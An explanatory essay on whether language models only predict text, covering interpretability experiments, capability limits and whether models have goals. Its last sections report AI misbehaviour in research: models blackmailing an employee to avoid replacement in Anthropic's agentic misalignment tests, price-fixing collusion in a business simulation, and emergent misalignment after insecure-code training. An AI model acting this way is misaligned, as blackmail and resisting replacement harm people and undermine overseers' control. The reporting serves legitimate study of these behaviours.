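Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that Haiku improvises its rhymes. A model that writes one token at a time could start a line anyhow and look for a rhyming word when it reached the end. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The tracing suggested a different order of events:

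1. The first line ends in "it", which activates features for words that rhyme with that sound.
2. At the line break, before the second line has any words, these activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features influence the words in between. They strengthen features for making a comparison, which promote "like".
4. At the end of the line, they promote "rabbit" itself.

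The researchers tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break. Haiku then wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit", replacing "like" earlier in the line with a transition that suited the new ending. When the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, the likely ending changed to "green". The same intervention at any other token had no effect, so the model chose the ending at the line break.

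To see how often this works, they took 25 poems at random and injected "rabbit" or "green". Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written a line ending in "night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with "light", but the model still wrote a grammatical line leading up to the injected word. One of the "rabbit" lines ended in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

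Training on prediction can reward this kind of planning. Human poets often choose a rhyme first and write towards it, so a model that has worked out the likely last word can better predict the words before it. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* presented the finding as contrary to the belief that models are "merely sophisticated autocomplete machines". The finding does contradict the mechanism claim, at least for these poems, but it is consistent with the output claim, since Haiku still produced the couplet one token at a time.

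The team found features for planned words in only about half of the 25 poems they examined. In the others, either their tools missed the plan or there wasn't one. With so few poems, the true success rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The plans they found also covered only a single line, which is much less than planning a whole poem or a project.

### Counting to the end of the line

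Rhyming is a special case, so a sceptic might prefer evidence from a more routine task, such as predicting line breaks. Old emails, source code and scanned documents often break their lines at a fixed width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where the breaks fall. This is a literal case of next-token prediction, because the correct answer is a newline token. The model can't see how much room is left on a line, as a person can, because it receives only a sequence of tokens and isn't shown how long each one is.

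Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In one example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which with its space would bring the line to 51, so the model has to start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46. The last two words before the prediction are the same in both cases, and the choice depends on a subtraction involving quantities that the text never states.

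Haiku does the subtraction geometrically. It represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve that winds, somewhat like a spring, through six dimensions of its activations. A separate dimension for each count would require too many dimensions, and a single straight line would make nearby counts hard to tell apart. Haiku represents the line width on another curve. Parts of the attention layers rotate one curve against the other so that they line up at a particular gap between count and width. Several of these parts, each tuned to a different gap, together estimate how many characters are left. The model represents that number and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

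The interventions support this account. Erasing the part of the activations that holds the count seriously worsened Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the count of 42 with other values, this changed whether Haiku broke the line. They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, and they compare these sequences to visual illusions.

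The study also shows that a probe can predict a quantity accurately even when it is based on a wrong assumption about how the model stores that quantity. A simple probe based on the assumption that the count lay along a straight line explained 98.5% of the count's variation, but the model doesn't store the count that way.

Counting characters doesn't take much intelligence, and Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can learn to break lines. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on models that anyone can download, found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model breaks lines. Even so, predicting a line break takes measurement, subtraction and comparison, which makes next-token prediction less trivial than the word "just" suggests.

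### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well but learn less than one might hope. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applied to much else. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's law.

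Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting many different suns, turned the positions into tokens, and trained a network about the size of GPT-2 to predict the next position. It predicted accurately, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on the planet. A network that already represented Newton's law in some form should have learned this quickly, but its force predictions were poor. The formula that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems, so the network hadn't learned a single consistent law, even a wrong one. The researchers conclude that it had assembled piecemeal rules that worked for predicting positions but didn't carry over to predicting forces.

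Their general method is to give a network many small new tasks and see how it extrapolates. In each task, the answers depend only on the true state of some world, such as the position on a board. A network that organizes its knowledge around that state should treat two inputs alike if they lead to the same state, and differently if they don't. The Othello test complicates the earlier result, because the networks extrapolated according to which next moves were legal rather than according to the board itself, and two different boards can allow the same moves.

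The two Othello findings are compatible. A network can compute the state of the board and use it to find legal moves, as the interventions indicate, without basing new learning on it. "It has a world model" can mean that the network uses the board in this way or, in a more demanding sense, that it bases new learning on the board.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the orbit network's failure to its tokens. The original study cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which bins were close together in space. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. The network could hardly have found a law that depends on distance from such an inaccurate map.

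Liu and colleagues gave a similar network the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole path and instead developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

This shows that the failure wasn't inherent in learning by prediction, though not that prediction leads to the deeper law by itself. The successful network predicted numbers rather than tokens, and the researchers limited its input to the recent past because they knew that Newton's laws need nothing earlier. An ellipse predicts the next position as well as a force does, so a training objective that scores only positions does little to favor Newton's laws over Kepler's. Both studies also used networks trained only on orbits,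 so they are weak evidence about what a model trained on physics textbooks has learned.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Research on how real language models do arithmetic gives the deflationist some support. Ameisen and colleagues report that Haiku adds numbers by combining many narrow rules, such as "the answer ends in 5" and "the answer is around 50", rather than by the single general procedure one might have expected. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found rules of this kind and called them a "bag of heuristics". Ameisen and colleagues prefer "graph of heuristics", because in Haiku the simple rules feed into more precise ones in stages.

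Haiku uses these narrow rules in a wide range of contexts. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 must be added to one ending in 9. It was also active in a list of academic references when Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although nothing in the reference looked like a sum. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

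The model applies a rule to every pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9, so it isn't looking up memorized sums as Block's lookup table would. It also doesn't use the general method that children learn at school. Someone who says that the model "really understands addition" would expect it to handle numbers of any length, and rules that work for two digits don't guarantee that.

### What circuit tracing misses

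The Anthropic results come from cases where the method worked, which Lindsey and colleagues call a biased sample. They say that tracing gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures a small fraction of what the model is doing. On the other three quarters, the model might be doing more planning and inference, or a great deal of shallow pattern matching.

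One problem is that the substitute network only partly reproduces the original. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original for only half the prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues had left out those where the original was very confident. To study a prompt, they add correction terms that make the two networks agree exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. When a user wrote a request for malicious software in scrambled capital letters, almost everything in the diagram for those words consisted of corrections, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

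Another gap is that the diagrams show what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why. The labels are also less precise than they look. The team collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active in all of them, so a label such as "say 'during'" covers several narrower features that researchers grouped by hand.

Finally, a substitute network can reach the right answers through the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy problem with a known solution to test the type of substitute that Anthropic used. The substitute could turn a computation of several steps into a sum of one-step computations. In the Dallas example, this kind of error would be more likely to hide the Texas step than to invent it, though it might exaggerate the direct link from Dallas to Austin. The better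 safeguard against such errors is the researchers' test on the real model, which answered Sacramento when they changed it. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the method for small open models, so outsiders can now run such checks.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers built substitute networks because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If neurons can be interpreted after all, researchers can study a model directly and worry less about whether a substitute matches it faithfully.

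In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated, as a working hypothesis, that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, supports a narrower version of this claim. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that a fact is usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stand for related concepts.

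A mechanism with too many parts isn't readable, even if each part is. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review.

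Two of the leading teams have stopped making a complete explanation their main aim and now concentrate on more immediate problems, such as catching a model's misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Smith and colleagues, 2025), and Anthropic's followed in December 2026 with Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason Lindsey gives bears on the mechanism claim. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of its reasoning can now be studied only with interpretability tools.

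### What is left of the mechanism claim

A few solid counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that language models use only surface statistics, because the claim covers everything a model does. The Sacramento swap, the rewritten couplets and the altered character count are solid because in each case researchers changed an internal state and got the specific result they had predicted. These experiments show that some language models sometimes infer intermediate facts, keep track of quantities that the text doesn't state, and choose a word several words ahead. The Othello interventions show that a network can work out the state of the board from a record of moves alone.

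The evidence still allows the more modest claim that models rely on shallow patterns and narrow rules much of the time. The arithmetic results fit this claim, but tracing fails too often to show how much of a model's behaviour the claim describes. No one has shown that a language model answers every question from a single model of the world, and the orbit study gives reason not to infer one from accurate predictions.

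None of these experiments tests for human-like understanding. Haiku measures where a line should end by rotating curves in six dimensions, while a person writing a birthday card looks at the edge of the card. Both get the line break right, but that doesn't show that the model sees the page.

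## What the description implies about capability

A capability is something a system can reliably do under stated conditions, whatever the process behind it. Three common arguments fail to establish that a system trained to predict text must have a ceiling, meaning that some tasks will stay out of its reach however much text and computing power its developers use. The arguments are that text contains only words, that small errors add up when a model writes one token at a time, and that a model learns from existing data. A recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with any of them. But models still get easy questions wrong, and those failures are good evidence about how far anyone can rely on the models.

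### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), published a year before the "stochastic parrots" paper, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case for a limit on what language models can do. They argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, defining meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker uses it to communicate.

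In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is superb at spotting patterns and learns to predict each person's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon with only some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what any of these words refer to, so it can't help.

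Bender and Koller gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, which produced sentences that were on topic but useless. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no pure language model could solve this problem. Their third example was a model that had read all the Java code on GitHub but had never seen what a program outputs. They wrote that nobody should expect it to work out a program's output.

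The prediction about arithmetic failed within months. GPT-3, also a pure text predictor, added two-digit numbers without error when its prompt contained a few worked examples. Any current chatbot gives sensible advice about the bear. The Java prediction is hard to test in its strict form because real training text is full of programs printed next to their output.

The octopus was a poor guide to language models partly because it overheard only two people, whereas a model's training text includes accounts of bears, sticks and spears by many people with first-hand experience of them. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, point out that web text has a lot of information "hidden" in it, which models partly reconstruct because doing so improves their predictions. They also discuss a related argument, that children can't learn a language just by listening to the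 radio. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish what a different kind of learner can get from vastly more text.

A defender can fairly reply that the paper was about understanding, which good advice about bears doesn't prove. The earlier arguments about a model's causal history apply here too. But if a system can give the right answers without understanding them, its lack of understanding doesn't limit which answers it can give. A defender can also point out that Bender and Koller discussed systems trained on text alone, whereas developers now add images, human feedback and the results of running programs. But then the argument doesn't cover today's systems.

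### An error at every token

Yann LeCun, who for years led AI research at Meta, has argued since 2023 that writing one token at a time dooms long answers. Suppose that every token has a small probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, a 1,000-token answer succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. With a lower error rate, the chance of success still falls toward zero as answers get longer, but more slowly.

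The algebra is right. But it assumes that every token carries the same risk, that the risks are independent, and that nothing ever corrects an error. Changing any of these assumptions changes the result a good deal:

| Assumption | Chance that a 1,000-token answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% risk at every token, no correction | 37% |
| No risk in half the answers, 0.2% per token in the other half | 57% |
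| 0.1% risk at only 40 of the 1,000 tokens | 96% |
| 0.1% risk at every token, but the model corrects 99% of its errors | 99% |

The row with two kinds of answer has the same average error rate as LeCun's case, but more answers succeed because the errors are concentrated in the hard ones, as expected if some questions are harder than others. The row with 40 risky tokens has so few because most words in a text are nearly forced once the important choices are made. In the Alibaba experiment described earlier, a small share of token choices accounted for most of the difference between a weaker and a stronger model.

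Correction matters most over long tasks. A model that reasons before answering can notice a mistake and fix it, and a model that writes software can run it and read the error message. If a model makes one error per 1,000 tokens on average and corrects 99% of them, a 10,000-token answer has about a 90% chance of ending up free of errors. Success therefore depends on the rate of uncorrected errors, and writing token by token doesn't determine that rate.

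Strategy games are a reasonable test, since they require long sequences of decisions in which an early mistake can lose the game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results for *Slay the Spire*, a card game that models played through its ordinary screen without help. In six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty Astra won only 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The hard version isn't much longer than the easy one, so Astra's drop from 98% to 17% is due more to difficulty than to the number of tokens.

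### Rearranging the training data

People also say that a model can only rearrange what is in its training data. This is trivially true if it means that every output consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, just as every English novel consists of the same 26 letters and some punctuation. The claim is more interesting if it means that a model can't produce a correct result unless something very similar is in the data.

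A counterexample to that would be a correct answer to a question that nobody had answered before. Somebody would have to check the answer without relying on the model. It would also help to name the question in advance, because otherwise a company could try thousands of questions and publicize the few that its model happened to get right.

The Riemann hypothesis meets all these conditions. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which would imply a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that Alpöge published it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument.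 The proof ran to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean's standard library, and several proof checkers by different programmers accepted every step. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. These checks mean that people can accept the result without trusting Claude or Anthropic.

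The choice of problem matters too. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, as saying that people could previously ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He says that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, and that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

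The proof may well recombine known ideas. Alpöge describes the approach as "combining two quite different ideas present in a toy setting", meaning a simpler version of the problem. But mathematicians also recombine ideas, and Grzankowski and colleagues note broad agreement that human creativity relies heavily on imitating and reworking earlier material. It may be fair to say that a model only recombines ideas, but if recombination can lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that doesn't limit what the model can do very much.

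### Guidance, search and proof checking

Claude didn't prove the theorem alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of language models, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in his post *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* But he argues that it took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that current AI couldn't have done it without that guidance.

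*Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length, and the account supports the part about guidance. Alpöge had planned since student days to work on the problem, chose the line of attack and steered the work to a setting that resembled the simpler case. After that, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof was a joint achievement. Nobody has reported trying it without Alpöge, so we don't know whether Claude could have found it alone. But Marcus's point alone doesn't establish the recombination argument, because a model that could only repeat what people already knew couldn't have overtaken the expert who was guiding it.

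OpenAI's results from October 2026 involved much less guidance. Retraction Watch reported that month that the company had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Its success rate was therefore roughly one in eleven, which is remarkable for open problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error. Only about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean among mathematicians.

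Checking turns an unreliable source of ideas into a reliable source of proofs. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 500 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a checker that recognizes correct proofs can then pick out. The arithmetic is the same as LeCun's, except that repetition now raises the chance of success. Without a checker, about five of the 500 attempts would still be correct, but nobody could easily tell which.

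The length of the Riemann proof supports the same point. If each of its 17 million lines had carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error, the whole proof would have come out correct about once in 24 million tries, so luck can't explain the result. A checker that rejects a bad step shows the writer where to try again, so a proof can become very long without errors accumulating. Developers can also use such a checker in training, through reinforcement learning.

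A deflationist might object that this credits the predictor with work done by the checker and the mathematician. That is a good reason to state the conditions under which a system succeeded, and nobody should infer from the proof that Claude is reliable without a checker. Yudkowsky forecasts that the methods will make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which excludes much ordinary work. But the objection doesn't establish a ceiling on what can be done with a predictor, because people use models together with tools and colleagues, and a limit on one part needn't limit the whole.

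### Reasoning from failures

If general arguments don't establish a ceiling, sceptics can still point to particular failures. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy. They compare it to a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everybody else's. The tutor would start to suspect cheating or memorized answers. Applied to a model, the argument goes like this:

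1. If a model has some ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of that type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

This argument is much better than "it just predicts tokens" because it depends on what the model does. Its conclusion is also suitably modest. But a failure can have other causes.

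Linguists distinguish competence, what somebody knows or can work out, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired hasn't lost the grammar. Language models' well-known miscounting of the r's in "strawberry" may be a similar case. The model can receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a perceptual limitation. It is a bit like having to spell a word you have only ever heard.

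If this explanation is right, the model should do better when the user types the letters separately. Without tests like this, an enthusiast could attribute every failure to performance.

People also make mistakes that nobody takes as proof that they can't think. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the mother, and models still gave it when users changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash. This resembles the Moses mistake, in which a familiar question triggers a familiar answer before anyone checks the details, though one critic called the models' answer "pure regurgitation".

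People aren't always consistent either. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers asked 70 people questions such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali if Ali faces it and then turns right. When they later repeated the questions each person had got wrong, the new answers matched the old ones only moderately well, so some of the original errors were slips rather than settled misunderstandings. These parallels show that a model can fail a task and still have the ability it requires, though they don't show that the model does have it.

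Successes can also mislead, because the training data may have included a public test or something close to it. The best remedy is to write new questions, but it isn't obvious how new they have to be. Changing only the names in a puzzle is probably not enough, and changing everything may turn it into a test of something else. Grzankowski and colleagues say that a sceptic who raises this objection should ideally be able to explain how much novelty is enough.

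Repeating a question helps with slips, whatever their cause. In 2023 van Dijk and colleagues recommended giving models the same question several times and in different words, instead of drawing conclusions from one answer. Google researchers have since built a benchmark that does this.

### Easy questions and ordinary work

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four variants, and the researchers tested whether models could solve the same kind of problem every time.

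The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same models averaged 86%. A gap like this is expected, because a model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. When the researchers instead gave the models four tries and counted any success, all five reached 100%, so they could solve these problems but didn't do so every time.

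The questions are also harder for models than ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to people. A score of 86% therefore doesn't mean that a leading model is inconsistent on one in seven of the simple questions people ask it.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of visual perception, also found models weak at counting things in pictures, with accuracy from 4.6% to 27.5%. The eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added all got the same 16% of questions wrong in all three runs. Failures that many different models share are better evidence of a real limitation than one model's odd mistake. As with "strawberry", these failures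 reveal more about what a model can perceive than about how it reasons, but they still matter to anyone who needs an accurate count.

Models show other weaknesses on work without a clear right answer. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, one attempt per task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. A manager would still have rejected the work or sent it back on every task.

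One failure illustrates the kind of error LeCun's argument is about. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Nothing in the task flagged the mistake, and Astra based its conclusion on the missing answers, treating them as an important finding about those models' abilities.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a November round with six newer models. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. The recombination claim fairly describes that tendency, but it is wrong about the limits of what models can do.

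These results keep changing, so they don't show an upper limit on capability either. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5, which also writes one token at a time, later met it on 15.8%.

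The failures still matter when deciding what to delegate. When an agent succeeds on only 15.8% of projects, a client without a quick way to check the work has to find the faults by hand. Epoch decides what to delegate task by task. It dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

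## Whether a text predictor can have goals

Some people conclude from "it only predicts text" that a language model can't want anything. Others read that a model resorted to blackmail in a test and conclude that it wants to survive. Both conclusions depend on what counts as a goal, and people use the word for at least four things:

- A training objective is what training improves, such as prediction accuracy.
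- An assigned task is what somebody tells the system to do, for instance in a prompt.
- A disposition is a tendency to bring about some outcome despite obstacles. If one route is blocked, the system tries another.
- A represented goal is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers the system towards it. Changing that state should redirect the system's behaviour.

### Four systems

| System | Training objective | Assigned task | Disposition | Represented goal |
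|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | Its setting, such as 20°C | Yes, with one means of acting | Barely: the setting stands for a temperature |
| Chess program that learned by playing itself | Winning | Playing this game | Yes, on the board | Yes, if it searches ahead for winning positions |
| Base model continuing a villain's speech | Predicting text | None, only text to continue | None towards the villain's aim | The villain's aim, as part of the story |
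| Coding agent | Predicting text, then earning reward | "Fix this bug" | Yes, within the task | Plausible, but only an intervention could show it |

A thermostat runs the heater for longer if someone opens a window, so it has a disposition to keep the room warm, though a very narrow one. If someone holds a candle to its sensor, the heater will stay off even as the room freezes. A chess program is more flexible and finds ways to beat defences it has never encountered. But it can only move pieces, and it won't stop anyone from unplugging it, even when it is about to win.

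Suppose a base model receives the opening of a speech in which a villain vows to black out a city. To continue the speech well, the model has to track what the villain wants. But if someone adds a paragraph in which the villain repents and takes up gardening, the model will continue from there. It won't steer the text back toward the blackout, so the goal belongs only to the character.

A coding agent also just writes tokens, but a computer runs some of them as commands. If its first fix fails, the agent can read the error message and try another. This behavior shows a disposition, regardless of the internal process that produces it. To show that a represented goal drives the behavior, researchers would have to find the internal state that represents the goal and change it, as they did with the rhymes that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned.

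### Being trained to predict and wanting to predict

Training a model on prediction doesn't give it a wish to predict. A system that wanted its predictions to come true would have a reason to steer the text towards something easy to predict. Pretraining never rewards such steering, because the next token in a training text is already fixed.

Training a model to predict text doesn't prevent it from having other goals, since capturing writers' purposes helps it predict what they write. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for results. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any human through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to copy. So reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in a network that starts with none, and language models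 now get a lot of this training.

### Playing the Assistant

If a chatbot seems to want something, the goal may belong to a character the model is playing. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described base models as "simulators", which can produce many characters without being any of them. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role.

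Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, build on both. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It then makes sense to say that the Assistant wants to help, much as Hamlet wants revenge, even if the network itself wants nothing.

This explains some otherwise odd behaviour. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model finished it with "making paperclips", the stock example in stories about AI taking over the world. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and think the model picked a secret that suited an AI character.

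The persona account would also explain a result called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. On this account, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more malicious in general.

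Other researchers tested this by training models on the same insecure code, but with the requests rewritten so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. Writing insecure code on request is no sign of malice, and the models did not become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened this feature and decreased when they suppressed it.

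These are good experiments, but they mainly test character rather than goals. A model can write that it would like to rule the world without doing anything to bring that about. The toxic-persona feature does drive behaviour, but it represents a type of person rather than an outcome, so it isn't a represented goal in the sense above.

### Whether anything behind the persona has goals

In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it colluded with other sellers to fix prices. According to the persona account, the Assistant was pursuing the profit. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether this explanation is complete, and describe three possibilities.

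On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own. At the other extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask it could take off. An intermediate view is that the network has a "router", a simple mechanism that selects which persona to show. If a company trained a chatbot to keep users talking, the network might learn to switch personas until one held the user's attention. The system would then be disposed to hold attention even if none of its personas cared about doing so.

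When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, it treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file. If the network had strong aims of its own, we would expect them to show even when the Assistant is absent, but they usually don't appear.

The second observation is evidence against the view that the model is a pure predictor. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it a task it likes if a coin lands heads and a harmful one it dislikes if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, so the model was predicting the user's words rather than the Assistant's. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails, the model kept favouring the outcome it preferred, while its base model stayed near even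 odds. Post-training had therefore biased the model's predictions towards what the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles whether the network has taken on the Assistant's preferences or the Assistant's traits simply leak into everything the model writes.

### Whether the outputs amount to action

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that having beliefs and desires requires both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They consider the evidence for representations strong, citing interpretability work such as the Othello experiments, but reach no firm conclusion about dispositions.

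Goldstein and Levinstein find it hard to decide whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. A chatbot may express one preference and then the opposite after a small change of wording, whereas someone who wants coffee still wants it however you phrase the question. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive, because it looks like planning, but not decisive.

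Grzankowski and colleagues are readier to attribute beliefs and desires to chatbots. They hold that both can be understood in undemanding terms, so attributing them to a chatbot is a reasonable default until someone gives a good reason not to. People attribute beliefs and desires to animals on similar terms, without assuming that a dog's desires are just like ours. To find out which desires a model has, researchers still have to put obstacles in its way and watch what it does.

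### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study of 2025 tested 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, a model worked as an AI agent at a fictional company, with a goal to pursue. It learned that the company was going to replace it and found emails showing that the employee responsible was having an affair. VentureBeat reported that leading models resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both replacement and a conflict over their goal. Some models also helped with corporate espionage. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers said that the models would normally refuse harmful requests and that the tests deliberately limited their choices.

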